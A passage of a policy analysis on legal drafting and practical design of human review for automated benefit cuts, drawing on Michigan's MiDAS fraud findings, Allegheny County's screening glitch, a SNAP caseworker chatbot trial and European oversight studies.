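A law that covers only AI would apply to Luis's case but probably not to Ray's or Denise's, which involve software that compares two records or checks a date. Legislators may still prefer the narrower law because a learning system is harder to predict and a broad law could cover every spreadsheet, although Colorado's 900 wrong rules were ordinary code rather than a learning system.

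A law can also define AI use too broadly. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (2024), which examines benefits decisions, makes this point about a draft of the 2024 White House memorandum. It argues that the draft's safeguards might suit a system that acts alone, as Michigan's fraud program did, but that government AI often works quite differently. A tool that puts a claimant's medical records in date order may not need the same safeguards as one that recommends ending the claimant's benefit.

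A legislature can deal with both problems by covering any automated output that leads to an adverse action. The law would then cover Ray and Denise but not the spreadsheet that tracks office supplies.

### Terminations or every adverse action

The case for review is strongest for terminations because people plan their lives around a benefit they already receive. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required states to offer a hearing before ending welfare payments. Requiring review only for terminations also keeps the number of reviews down.

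But an agency could avoid such a law by cutting a household's benefit to a few dollars a month instead of ending it. A reduction can also cause the same hardship as a termination. If Dana's benefit falls by $400, she has to find $400 worth of food somewhere else.

After terminations, overpayment findings are perhaps the actions that most need human review. They can leave someone in debt for years, and the agency rarely loses much by taking another two weeks to establish the amount. Luis would need this review if the state paid his claim first and accused him of fraud later.

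Review is harder to require for denials than for cuts, because a current recipient can keep her benefit during the review, while an applicant gets nothing until it ends. A law that covers denials therefore needs a deadline for the reviewer. Leaving denials out would save time, but a hungry family could then be turned away by software without anyone looking at the application.

### "Sole basis" or a person's decision

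Many drafters borrow from Europe's data protection law, which gives people a right not to face certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". An agency can comply with such a rule fairly easily, since it may still use software as long as something else also supports the decision, and almost anything might count. People design the software, choose its data and set its thresholds, so Huq argues that the European right has substance only if it requires human judgment after the machine has classified someone. The law also does not define a "meaningful" review, and according to Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, there is no guidance on how to judge its quality.

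All three cases show this weakness. The agency could say that a second death database confirmed Ray's death. It could say that it closed Denise's case because of the missing form, and that the software only flagged the date. In Luis's case, it could add an old address change to the score and call the result a combination of factors.

Requiring a person to decide removes some of these arguments. Many governments have endorsed this idea in their AI guidelines, according to *The right to human decision*, a comparison of the main proposals. But a person can decide very quickly. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for software to read the transcript and evidence from an unemployment hearing and recommend a ruling, which a referee would review and sign. It aimed to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. Agreeing would be much easier than disagreeing,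 because a referee who disagreed would have to revise the document, and the agency would then investigate the discrepancy.

A better text would require the reviewer to examine the evidence and decide independently, as Michigan's unemployment fraud statute does. It could also require the reviewer to explain in detail how far they relied on the computer, as Citron proposes for hearing officers. An auditor can check for missing reasons, although no wording can guarantee an honest review.

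### Every case or an exemption for simple facts

Some adverse actions hardly need a reviewer. If a woman tells the agency in writing that she has moved to another state and wants her case closed, a caseworker rereading the file will probably add nothing. Exempting such cases gives caseworkers more time for those where a review might change the decision.

A law that exempts any "verified" or "objective" fact from human review causes problems. Ray is alive despite his death match, yet death matches seem ideal for such an exemption, and Texas already lets a bot act on one. Checking whether Ray is alive is also easy and may take only a phone call.

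Even a yes-or-no check, such as whether Denise's form is in the system, can't show why the form is missing. She may never have sent it, the agency may have lost it, or no one may have opened the envelope. The form may also have been unnecessary. According to a class action that Citron describes, California's benefits system canceled Medicaid for more than 5,000 people on Medicare because they had not completed an annual review that neither federal nor state law required.

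Huq also considers saving time by offering a review only to people whose scores fall just past the cutoff. This makes sense for a well-tested prediction, because small errors matter most near the cutoff. It would work badly for data matches, where the worst mistakes often put people far past the cutoff, as when a program adds a stranger's full-time wages to someone's file.

A safe exemption would cover only facts the recipient has reported or confirmed herself. Silence should not count as confirmation. The Labor Department's exception for non-fraud overpayments is looser but still requires other evidence.

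### Letting software approve but not refuse

One-way automation lets software approve a benefit but requires a person to refuse one. Reviewing only refusals is reasonable because a wrong refusal can leave a family without food, while a wrong approval costs the program money. It also saves staff from reading thousands of approvals that no one objects to.

Parts of this idea are old. Citron describes schools matching their enrollment lists against benefit rolls and automatically registering eligible children for free or reduced-price lunches. Illinois, Kentucky and New Mexico already handle SNAP reports that show no changes similarly.

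The VA is stricter, because it says employees make all of its disability decisions, including approvals. An official told Congress that "every disability claim is decided by a trained VA employee", according to U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs, GAO Warns of Unintended Consequences*. Another official said the AI "will not deny a claim", Government Executive (2026) reported. The software searches a veteran's records and summarizes the evidence. The Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), the part of the department that handles these claims, states in *VSO Toolkit Overview* (2022) that this is not end-to-end automation. But the same document lists "automated eligibility determination" among its tools, so it is unclear from these labels how much the software decides.

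An automated tool can lead to wrong decisions even when employees have the final word, as they did at the VA. An early version of the VA's tool collected blood pressure readings for veterans who claimed benefits for hypertension. Its incomplete data led to several incorrect decisions, according to Fox News. In *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023), the department's inspector general stressed that employees still had to search for and review the evidence, even with the tool's summary. Current screens show employees which requirements a veteran has already met. An employee who sees no message for a requirement may assume that the proof does not exist.

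A former VA official told The War Horse, a news outlet that covers the military, that claims had spent about 86 percent of their pending time in work such as gathering, combining and understanding evidence. If so, software can save a great deal of time even when an employee makes the decision. The figure gives only a rough idea of how much delay human review adds, because understanding the evidence is part of a reviewer's job. Under the VA's approach, even a veteran with an obvious claim must wait for an employee, while one-way automation could pay the veteran sooner.

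Everyone else then has to wait longer. Suppose software refers 3,000 possible refusals a month to staff who can review only 2,500. After six months, 3,000 cases are waiting, which is more than a month's work. Current recipients can keep their benefits while they wait, though some may later have to repay them. Applicants get nothing while they wait, so the delay can hurt them as much as a formal refusal.

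If software has already approved the easy cases, reviewers may also learn to expect a problem in every file they receive. They may be right most of the time, which makes it easier to miss the files that have no problem.

Wrong approvals matter too, especially now that SNAP errors can cost states money. An agency can control this risk by checking a sample of automated approvals. Having a person review every approval, as California's unions preferred, would catch more overpayments but eliminate most of automation's time savings.

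A one-way rule must also define refusal carefully. An agency that freezes Luis's payments while it investigates has not refused his claim, but he still can't pay his rent. The law should treat a freeze as an adverse action and require a person to approve it.

### The three cases under each wording

Each row of the table tests one drafting choice, assuming that the rest of the law covers the case.

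| Wording | Ray's death match | Denise's missing form | Luis's fraud score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | No review | No review | Review |
| Every automated system | Review | Review | Review |
| Terminations only | Review | Review | No review of a denied application or an overpayment finding |
| No output as the "sole basis" | A second database may be enough | The agency can cite the missing form | Any other warning sign may be enough |
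| A person must decide | Someone signs, perhaps without calling him | Someone signs, perhaps without searching the mail | Someone signs, perhaps after seeing only the score |
| A person must examine the evidence and decide independently | Someone looks for proof that he is dead | Someone looks for the form | Someone looks for proof of fraud |
| "Verified facts" exempt | No review if two databases count as proof | No review if a blank record counts as a fact | Review |
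| Software may approve but not refuse | A person must close the case | A person must close the case | A person must refuse the claim or stop payment |

Luis needs the most careful reviewer because his score does not point to anything he did. An opinion article in Small Wars Journal (2026) criticizes a VA screening tool that treats a long trip to a medical exam as a warning sign, although rural veterans routinely travel far for specialized care. A reviewer who knows the area might see that explanation at once. Luis's reviewer could ask about his address and learn that he lives in a rooming house.

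Cases like Denise's will probably take the most staff time, given how many people CMS expects to lose Medicaid over paperwork. A legislature could reduce that work without exempting missing forms from review. It could let software search the unopened mail, send reminders and renew everyone whose eligibility it can confirm, then require a person to look at the remaining cases before coverage ends.

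## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

A law can require a caseworker to examine the evidence before benefits are cut, but she may still miss the mistake. Two measures of reviewers' performance are the override rate, which is the share of automated recommendations they reject or change, and the catch rate, which is the share of wrong automated adverse actions they stop. Suppose software recommends closing 1,000 cases, 200 of them wrongly, and reviewers reject 50 of the recommendations. Their override rate is 5 percent, but their catch rate could be anywhere from zero, if all 50 rejected recommendations were correct, to 25 percent, if all 50 were wrong.

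An agency can use its own records to count how often reviewers override the system. To measure what share of the system's errors they catch, someone has to determine independently which recommendations were wrong, and agencies rarely pay for that. Michigan did so for some of its cases under pressure from a lawsuit and the federal government. In Pennsylvania, a software glitch made it possible to identify some of the wrong recommendations.

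### How Michigan's system found fraud

From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to find fraud. It flagged conflicts between what claimants and employers had reported. Each flag led to a questionnaire, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, a ruling in a suit by five former claimants. The questionnaire asked claimants whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits, with a list of answers to choose from.

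The agency then applied its "logic trees", chains of if-then rules. It found fraud if a claimant did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by mail, or if she chose "I needed the money" as her reason, even if she had denied giving false information on purpose. The system looked back six years, so it sent questionnaires to people who had long since stopped claiming. It also kept writing to addresses after earlier letters had been returned. After one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, did not answer an online questionnaire, the agency billed her for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty.

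The often-cited figure that 93 percent of these fraud findings were wrong comes from an early, partial review, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) covered that December. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state had rechecked 22,427 of 53,633 cases and found no fraud in 20,965. The final figure was lower, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), released that August.

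| Results announced | Cases rechecked | Who made the original finding | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 22,427 | The computer | 93 percent |
| May 2017 | 14,454 | The computer, with some staff involvement | 47.5 percent |
| August 2017 (final) | 40,195 | The computer | 85 percent |
| August 2017 (final) | 22,589 | The computer, then an investigator | 44 percent |

The state reversed a total of 43,928 findings, or about 70 percent, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). The figures to cite for the case today are 85 and 44 percent.

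### Did Michigan's investigators make a difference?

The two groups are too different to support the conclusion that the investigators cut the error rate in half, and in some cases the investigators may have investigated little.

The court found that staff could make a fraud finding by following the same logic trees as the software. An employee who recorded that no reply had arrived and then followed the tree to a fraud finding took part in the decision without checking anything. The claimants who sued first alleged that people hardly ever reviewed the findings, but later dropped that claim and argued that the oversight was cursory at best.

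The groups also contained different kinds of cases. When the agency rechecked its findings, examiners overturned every one that rested on a claimant's failure to reply. A federal monitoring report had found that most of the fraud cases it reviewed were automated decisions of this kind. The computer's group therefore probably held more findings that the agency would reverse regardless of what an investigator did with them.

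It is not even clear which cases the computer decided. In the agency's final count, the computer decided 64 percent of the cases, but in connection with an earlier lawsuit, the agency had estimated that full automation accounted for only about 14.8 percent of its fraud findings. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* describes one claimant's file in which the final steps occurred seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., and carried the system's label for automatic changes. An agency witness nonetheless said an examiner had made the findings.

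The agency said that in most reversed cases, claimants had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Wrongly accusing them of fraud was still a grave error, because the penalty can be four times the overpayment. But the 85 percent figure measures wrong accusations of fraud, and the share of people who owed nothing was smaller. The final review left out 4,955 cases that claimants had already resolved through appeals.

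The investigators' work is hard to measure, mainly because the state rechecked only the flags they confirmed, not the ones they dropped. Suppose investigators received 10,000 flags, of which 8,500 were wrong, the same share as in the computer's group. If they confirmed all 1,500 correct flags and about 1,180 wrong ones, 44 percent of their findings would later prove wrong, even though they had caught 86 percent of the errors. If only 44 percent of the flags were wrong to begin with and investigators confirmed them all, 44 percent of their findings would again prove wrong, but they would have caught no errors. The court's account of the logic trees makes a low catch rate more believable, but the reversal figures are not enough to confirm it.

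The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency gave reasons for its first 6,872 reversals of cases with staff involvement. In 72 percent of them, it had spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks. This was agency policy, which the U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed. An employee who followed the policy would have made the same error, however closely they read the file. In another 15 percent, the agency reached the claimant during the recheck and learned something new, though staff had supposedly been in contact with the claimant the first time too, according to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). In 7.5 percent, useful information had arrived after the decision and sat in the file.

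Later appeals suggest that staff decisions were still open to challenge after the computer stopped deciding fraud. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed the agency's decision in 41 percent of cases. The figure covers all kinds of disputes, people choose whether to appeal, and hearings often bring out new facts, so it doesn't measure how often staff made errors. It does show that talking with the claimant can change many decisions.

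Compensation took years, and some of the wrongful findings were ten years old by the time settlement payments could start. In 2017, the agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million, but Democrats in the state House objected that this left out late fees and court costs that families had paid. Claimants in a separate class action settled for $20 million, and the court's final approval allowed payments to start in early 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

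### Poland's clerks and Nevada's referees

In 2014, Poland's job centers began using software to sort unemployed people into profiles by their "employment potential". The profile affected what help they could get. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the tool shut large numbers of people out of job programs and left them no right of appeal. A clerk was supposed to make the final decision, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that clerks changed the computer's result in fewer than 1 in 100 cases.

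The override rate was under 1 percent, but no one knows how many of the profiles were wrong, and a very accurate tool would also produce few overrides. Research described by HIIG, a German institute that studies the internet and society, suggests that accuracy was not the main reason. Many clerks left the decision to the computer. Others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted it to what the unemployed person expected. If any clerks in this last group did so by choosing how to enter the person's answers, they influenced the result without recording an override. The low rate therefore proves less than it seems to, but it should still worry anyone who relies on clerks as a safeguard.

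Nevada plans to have referees approve software-drafted unemployment appeal rulings in five minutes, but the plan doesn't yet show how many errors they would catch. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so an hour's hearing produces around 9,000 words, which take more than half an hour to read. A referee who heard the case herself would have her memory to help her, but in five minutes she could check only a point or two against the transcript, and she would have to guess which ones. The planned saving depends on most drafts being right and on referees not searching closely for errors in the rest.

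### Allegheny County's accidental test

The best field evidence in favor of reviewers comes from child welfare. In August 2016, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began giving its hotline workers a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. If a child's score for predicted risk of removal from the home was 18 or higher, the screen marked the case as a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

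A glitch then fed some wrong inputs into the score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the scores workers saw and the decisions they made. Their data covered 11,802 hotline reports from before and after the launch. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate.

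Workers sent 66 percent of all cases marked mandatory on for investigation. Among cases wrongly marked only because of the glitch, they sent on 57 percent and rejected the other 43 percent, even though each rejection needed a supervisor's agreement.

Workers were much better at noticing danger that the score had understated. Among cases with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. When investigation should have been mandatory, they were about as likely to investigate however low the displayed score was. Follow-up visits supported their choices. The county opened services for more than half of the families they investigated in this range whose scores had been too low.

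A wrong fraud flag is a false alarm, so the less impressive result matters more for someone facing a benefit cut. Workers followed most of the mandatory marks caused by the glitch, which were also false alarms. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no comparable pattern of workers discounting scores that were too high.

The study's conditions may have been more forgiving for reviewers than those of benefits work. Most of the glitch's errors were small, so many of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones. The researchers counted a score as wrong if it differed from the one the tool was meant to produce, but that intended score could also mispredict what would happen to a child. The workers were deciding only whether to investigate a family, and someone else would visit before the county took further action. In benefits work, the caseworker who approves a termination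 may be the last person to see the file before payments stop.

### Trials with benefits caseworkers

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) assigned the machine's answers at random, so they could show what reviewers would have done without the machine, which a field study can rarely do. Between May and July 2025, they gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit groups in Los Angeles a test of 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP. The questions reflected mistakes that auditors find in real SNAP cases, and auditors from two states checked the answers. A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestions, and the researchers decided in advance which ones would be wrong.

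Caseworkers without help answered 49 percent of the questions correctly, and those with a chatbot averaged about 70 percent. Even the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53 to 73 percent of the time, raised the average by 8 points. These averages don't show how caseworkers did when the chatbot was wrong. For the 35 questions where at least some caseworkers got a wrong suggestion, the table gives the share caseworkers answered correctly.

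| Questions | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75 percent | 30 percent | 85 percent |
| Medium (11) | 54 percent | 22 percent | 79 percent |
| Hard (20) | 22 percent | 13 percent | 68 percent |

On the easy questions, most caseworkers knew the answer but abandoned it when the chatbot disagreed. Only four questions were easy, and the researchers classified them as easy because the control group did well on them, which may exaggerate the drop in accuracy somewhat. But the same pattern holds for the 11 medium questions.

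The caseworkers sometimes trusted the chatbot too little. On hard questions, those whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65 percent correctly, so they rejected much of its correct advice. They couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they agreed with it about as often whether its accuracy was high or low.

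These results don't directly measure how often reviewers would catch errors in real cases. The study counted a caseworker as failing if she rejected a wrong suggestion but then chose a different wrong answer, although in a real case she might have stopped the cut. The participants help people apply for benefits and don't decide cases. They work across many programs, and only 4 percent called themselves very familiar with the material. The researchers asked them not to look anything up, and more than a third failed a check for careful reading. A state eligibility specialist with a policy manual and the case file should do better, but how much better is unknown.

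The trial can also sound more reassuring than it should. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a report on the chatbot that inspired the trial, says the chatbot improved caseworker accuracy by an average of 40 percent. That appears to be a relative increase, since accuracy rose 21 percentage points from 49 percent. The report also describes a 14-week pilot in which caseworkers tended to use the tool less over time. The chatbot answered 76 to 82 percent of the test's questions correctly, so a caseworker who used it would get a wrong answer to about one question in five.

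*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, which tested AI on a narrower task. Eight Colorado adjudicators who decide real unemployment claims drafted follow-up questions to claimants and employers on old cases, alternating between weeks with an AI tool and weeks without it. Six quality reviewers then compared the drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

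All eight adjudicators in the trial called the AI tool useful. It saved an average of four seconds per case, which could be due to chance, and the quality reviewers had no clear preference for the drafts written with it. The trial included no planted errors in the AI's output, so it can't show whether adjudicators would catch them. But the adjudicators' opinion of the tool was more favorable than its measured results, so an agency that asks its reviewers whether the process works may hear that it does when nothing has improved.

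### European experiments on deference and bias

Two large European studies tested officials and other professionals who worked outside benefits. In one, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with evidence that contradicted it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc measured automation bias by whether participants followed the algorithm more than the expert. They found none in any of the experiments, which involved 605 participants, 904 participants and 1,345 civil servants.

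The second experiment found that participants were more likely to follow a prediction if it matched a stereotype about the person's group, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this selective deference, although summaries of the work sometimes attribute it to officials. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that they were on their guard because the experiment took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, with the help of a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud.

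The test compares how much people defer to a machine with how much they defer to a person. Someone who accepted every recommendation from both would show no automation bias by this measure, but would catch no errors. So although the study is good evidence that officials don't defer to computers more than to people, it is weak evidence that they check the computers' recommendations.

*The impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair. They followed both equally often, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests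 ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

These were hypothetical choices by people in private firms, and a bank has different duties from a benefits agency. But the failure is easy to understand, because a person who sees one application at a time can't see that a system rejects women more often than men.

### Ben Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, drew the most sweeping conclusion from this research in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that the evidence shows people mostly can't spot an algorithm's mistakes and correct them. Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world that called for people to oversee government algorithms, and all rested on the assumption that people can do this. Some barred decisions by a machine alone, some stressed that officials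 could depart from its advice, and some required officials' involvement to be meaningful.

His second objection is that the policies may lead a legislature to accept a tool it would otherwise reject, because it believes a caseworker will catch the errors. The agency and the vendor can then blame the caseworker when something goes wrong. On this view, a weak review is worse than none, because it removes the pressure to fix or abandon a bad system.

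Green argues that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The Allegheny County study complicates the first part of Green's argument. Workers there corrected some of the algorithm's errors while handling real families' cases, and they had to persuade a supervisor to do so. This contradicts the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, if that is what Green means. But the workers still went along with wrong scores 57 percent of the time, which is consistent with the weaker claim that no one should assume people can oversee algorithms.

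Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price accept much of his diagnosis but see more uses for a person. *Humans in the Loop* (2023) argues that, besides correcting mistakes, a person may explain a decision, treat the applicant with dignity or slow a process down. They want laws to specify the person's role and provide what it requires. A reviewer whose job is to phone Dana before a cut has a clear task and doesn't need to be able to judge an algorithm to do it.

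Green's proposal also has a practical problem, because public approval happens once, at the start, while records go out of date every day. An agency could win approval for a well-tested data match and still apply an old wage report to the wrong month. His rule also might not cover the ordinary eligibility systems that states already run, unless a legislature applied it to them.

His demand for evidence is the part most worth keeping, because none of the studies above measured how many wrongful benefit cuts government caseworkers stop. An agency that says its reviewers will catch errors should have to support that prediction with data from its own staff and cases.

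### What raises or lowers the catch rate

The studies vary so much that the conditions of the review probably matter more than any general human tendency to trust machines. Access to other evidence seems to matter a great deal. Allegheny's workers could hear the caller and search the county's records themselves, so when the glitch set a family's history to zero, they could still look up the true history. MiDAS's logic trees gave staff little evidence besides a claimant's multiple-choice answers or her failure to respond, and even a careful reviewer could not have judged from that whether she had meant to lie.

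The effect of time is harder to isolate because none of these studies gave some reviewers more time than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research, much of it on pilots and doctors, in which time pressure and complex tasks appeared to increase reliance on automated advice. The Colorado trial hints that time may also matter in benefits work. Quality reviewers preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the ones the agency had actually sent, by 56 percent to 26 percent. Adjudicators in the trial had no backlog and saw all the relevant data on one screen, but they may also have been better than average or tried harder because researchers were watching. The result could be a reason to test lighter caseloads, but it doesn't prove that they work.

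In Los Angeles, caseworkers spent a median of 37 seconds on a question with a chatbot's suggestion and 38 seconds without one. Working out their own answer and then comparing it with the suggestion should have taken longer, so many were probably judging whether the suggestion sounded right.

The caseworkers in Los Angeles had four years' experience on average, and those with more did only slightly better. Practice at making the same decision without the tool seems to help more. Allegheny's workers had learned to screen calls before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt that people hired later would necessarily do as well. This lack of practice will become more common in benefits agencies, where a caseworker who started in 2026 may never have worked out a household's income without a figure already supplied by software.

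Reviewers who see the machine's answer first can disregard what they already know, as happened with the easy SNAP questions. The trial compared a suggestion with no suggestion, so it didn't test whether caseworkers would do better if they had to commit to an answer before seeing the chatbot's, but its results are a good reason to try that. Explanations are less certain to help. Allegheny's tool gave none, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think one might have exposed the glitch or persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the original records.

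Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. The more often caseworkers in the SNAP trial had agreed with the chatbot, the more likely they were to agree again, regardless of the chatbot's quality. In other research that De-Arteaga and colleagues describe, people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it repeat a mistake. A benefits reviewer rarely gets that chance. If she approves a wrongful closure and the family doesn't appeal, she will never hear about it, and if they do appeal, the result may go to another office. The Dutch civil servants had just received such feedback by watching a national scandal unfold.

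Finally, an agency can discourage reviewers from disagreeing with the system by making it more work than agreeing. A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, advised Michigan that MiDAS should recommend decisions to an examiner, and that the examiner should need a manager's approval only to go against the system. The firm also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too hard on claimants. In hindsight, that reluctance was one of the agency's better safeguards. Nevada's plan would also have made disagreeing more work for a referee.

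Caseworkers do override software even when they need a supervisor's approval. Allegheny's workers declined a third of all mandatory cases under such a requirement. But the extra step discourages overrides. If a caseworker with 40 files can approve a cut with one click but needs a manager's signature to stop it, her agency will see few overrides and won't know whether that is because the software was right.

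## Setting up the review: steps, records and staff time

An agency can make stopping a wrongful cut as easy for a caseworker as approving one only if it designs each step of her work to do so. A full review has seven steps: the caseworker receives the flag, opens the source records, forms her own view before she sees the system's recommendation, contacts the household if facts are missing, applies the program's rule, writes her reasons, and releases or stops the notice. Research on reviewers supports some of these steps better than others.

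### From the flag to the source records

The flag should give a caseworker a question to answer, such as whether Dana still works at the warehouse, and Dana's benefit should stay the same until the caseworker answers it. If the software instead drafted a closure notice and sent it on a set date unless someone intervened, cases would keep moving, but the software would end the benefit by itself if the caseworker fell ill or had too many cases. An auditor can check for this failure by looking for notices that went out before anyone opened the case.

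The Dutch data protection authority makes a similar distinction, according to a 2025 paper from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. The authority accepts automated risk selection by the tax and benefits offices without a specific law if they use it only to decide whether to ask questions or gather information. A human must meaningfully handle the case before the person faces consequences, and other conditions apply. Under this approach, Luis's fraud score could lead to a phone call but not to a freeze on his payments.

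The caseworker then opens the wage report itself, Dana's application and her pay stubs, and searches any mail the agency hasn't scanned. A summary would be faster to read, but it would leave out whatever the software had missed. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) for people who design reviews, suggests asking whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm and, if not, whether they can get it. Its examples of what a person might notice are a misplaced comma that makes an amount look like fraud and an address field that is blank because the address is protected.

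If caseworkers don't open the source documents, the system's log will show it. The log can't show that someone read a document, but a caseworker who had a 40-page file open for six seconds very likely didn't read it.

### Forming a view and asking the household

The caseworker should work out the household's income and enter her figure before the screen shows the system's result. She will already know that the case was flagged, because every case in her queue was. But the agency can hide the software's figure of $3,200 a month, and its recommendation to close the case, until she has entered her own figure.

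The main reason to try this is the Los Angeles trial, in which caseworkers gave up correct answers when a chatbot disagreed. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes the same pressure in hiring. An interviewer who thinks a candidate lacks leadership skills may start to doubt herself if an algorithm gives the cover letter a 9, because her judgment is harder to explain than a number.

Busy caseworkers may type anything to reach the next screen. The data will then contain blank first answers, or first answers that caseworkers changed to match the system almost every time the two disagreed. Some of those changes will be right, so a manager should read a few dozen of the files before deciding the step has failed.

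If a fact is still unclear from the records, the caseworker has to ask someone. A specific question, such as when Dana left the warehouse, will probably get a more useful answer than a form letter asking her to verify her income. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wants reviewers to be free to contact people, but warns that a request for information can be unpleasant and that further investigation can affect someone significantly. Calling the warehouse spares Dana the request but may reveal to her former employer that she receives SNAP. Asking the household first is usually better, unless the program also requires evidence from the employer, as unemployment insurance does.

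This step can fail without anyone noticing. A letter goes to an old address, or the only phone call comes while Dana is serving lunch at the school, and the file is marked "no response". Signs of this failure are returned mail, a large share of cases closed because nobody replied, and people who call soon after a cut to say they never heard from the agency. A caseworker should try at least two ways of reaching the household, and search the unopened mail again, before she concludes that it hasn't responded. Waiting for a reply takes days, but very little of the caseworker's time.

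### From the rule to the notice

Once she has the facts, the caseworker can rerun the software with the correct income or calculate the benefit by hand. Rerunning it is quicker and avoids arithmetic mistakes, but it repeats any error in the code. A hand calculation can expose such an error and gives newer staff practice they would otherwise never get. A reasonable compromise is to calculate by hand whenever the software's result is surprising, and in a fixed share of other cases.

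Neither method helps if the agency's own policy is wrong, as it was when Michigan spread a quarter's wages evenly across the weeks. The agency may not discover the error until hearing officers have repeatedly reversed its decisions on the same point. Caseworkers therefore need someone to report suspected policy errors to. That person needs the authority to put every similar case on hold, because correcting one file doesn't fix the others.

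The written reasons should state the fact that decided the case and identify the document that proves it. For example, "warehouse confirmed that her last day was June 30" is specific to Dana's file, while "Income exceeds limit per wage match" would fit thousands. Choosing a reason code from a menu is faster and lets the agency count reasons, so it makes sense to require both a code and a written sentence. Some caseworkers will paste the same sentence into every file, and a search for repeated text will catch them. If a generative tool drafts the reasons, the wording will vary, so that search will stop working and the reasons will no longer show that a person thought about the case.

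The agency should ask caseworkers to write the same amount whether they agree or disagree with the automated system's decision. If they have to explain only disagreements, they can save five minutes on each case by agreeing.

Finally, the reviewer releases the notice or stops it. If one choice needs a manager's signature, the other should too. An agency that worries about overpayments may want a manager to look at the cuts that staff stop, but the manager can do this afterward by checking a sample of them and a sample of the cuts that staff release.

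Stopping the notice may not be enough, because the next nightly match may flag Dana again if the caseworker can't mark the warehouse wages as out of date. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests asking whether reviewers can "disregard, complement or correct data in the algorithm". If the same old record repeatedly triggers flags on one case, that is a good sign that reviewers can't do this.

### What the caseworker needs

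A caseworker can complete all seven steps and still have no influence on the result. For the review to be meaningful, she needs competence, authority, information, time and assurance that nobody will penalize her for disagreeing with the automated system.

A reviewer is competent if she knows the program well enough to work out a benefit herself and understands how the software tends to go wrong. She has authority if she can stop the notice of a benefit cut without having to persuade someone else. The agency gives her information by letting her open the original records and talk to the household.

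Managers can unintentionally leave a reviewer too little time. A target of 100 cases in an eight-hour day allows less than five minutes for each, which is not enough to call anyone.

Penalties for disagreeing with the automated system are rarely explicit. If an agency ranks staff by cases completed per hour, a reviewer who phones households looks slower than one who clicks "approve". If supervisors question only the cuts a reviewer stops, she will learn to stop fewer. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a firm that handles claims for insurers and tells its staff not to decide in the policyholder's favor too often. The way SNAP's error rate is calculated gives the program's managers a reason to hint at something similar.

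### Tests in Europe, the United Kingdom and Canada

Regulators abroad have tried to distinguish a real review from a token one. Their tests don't bind American benefits agencies, but legislators can borrow from them and auditors can use them as a standard.

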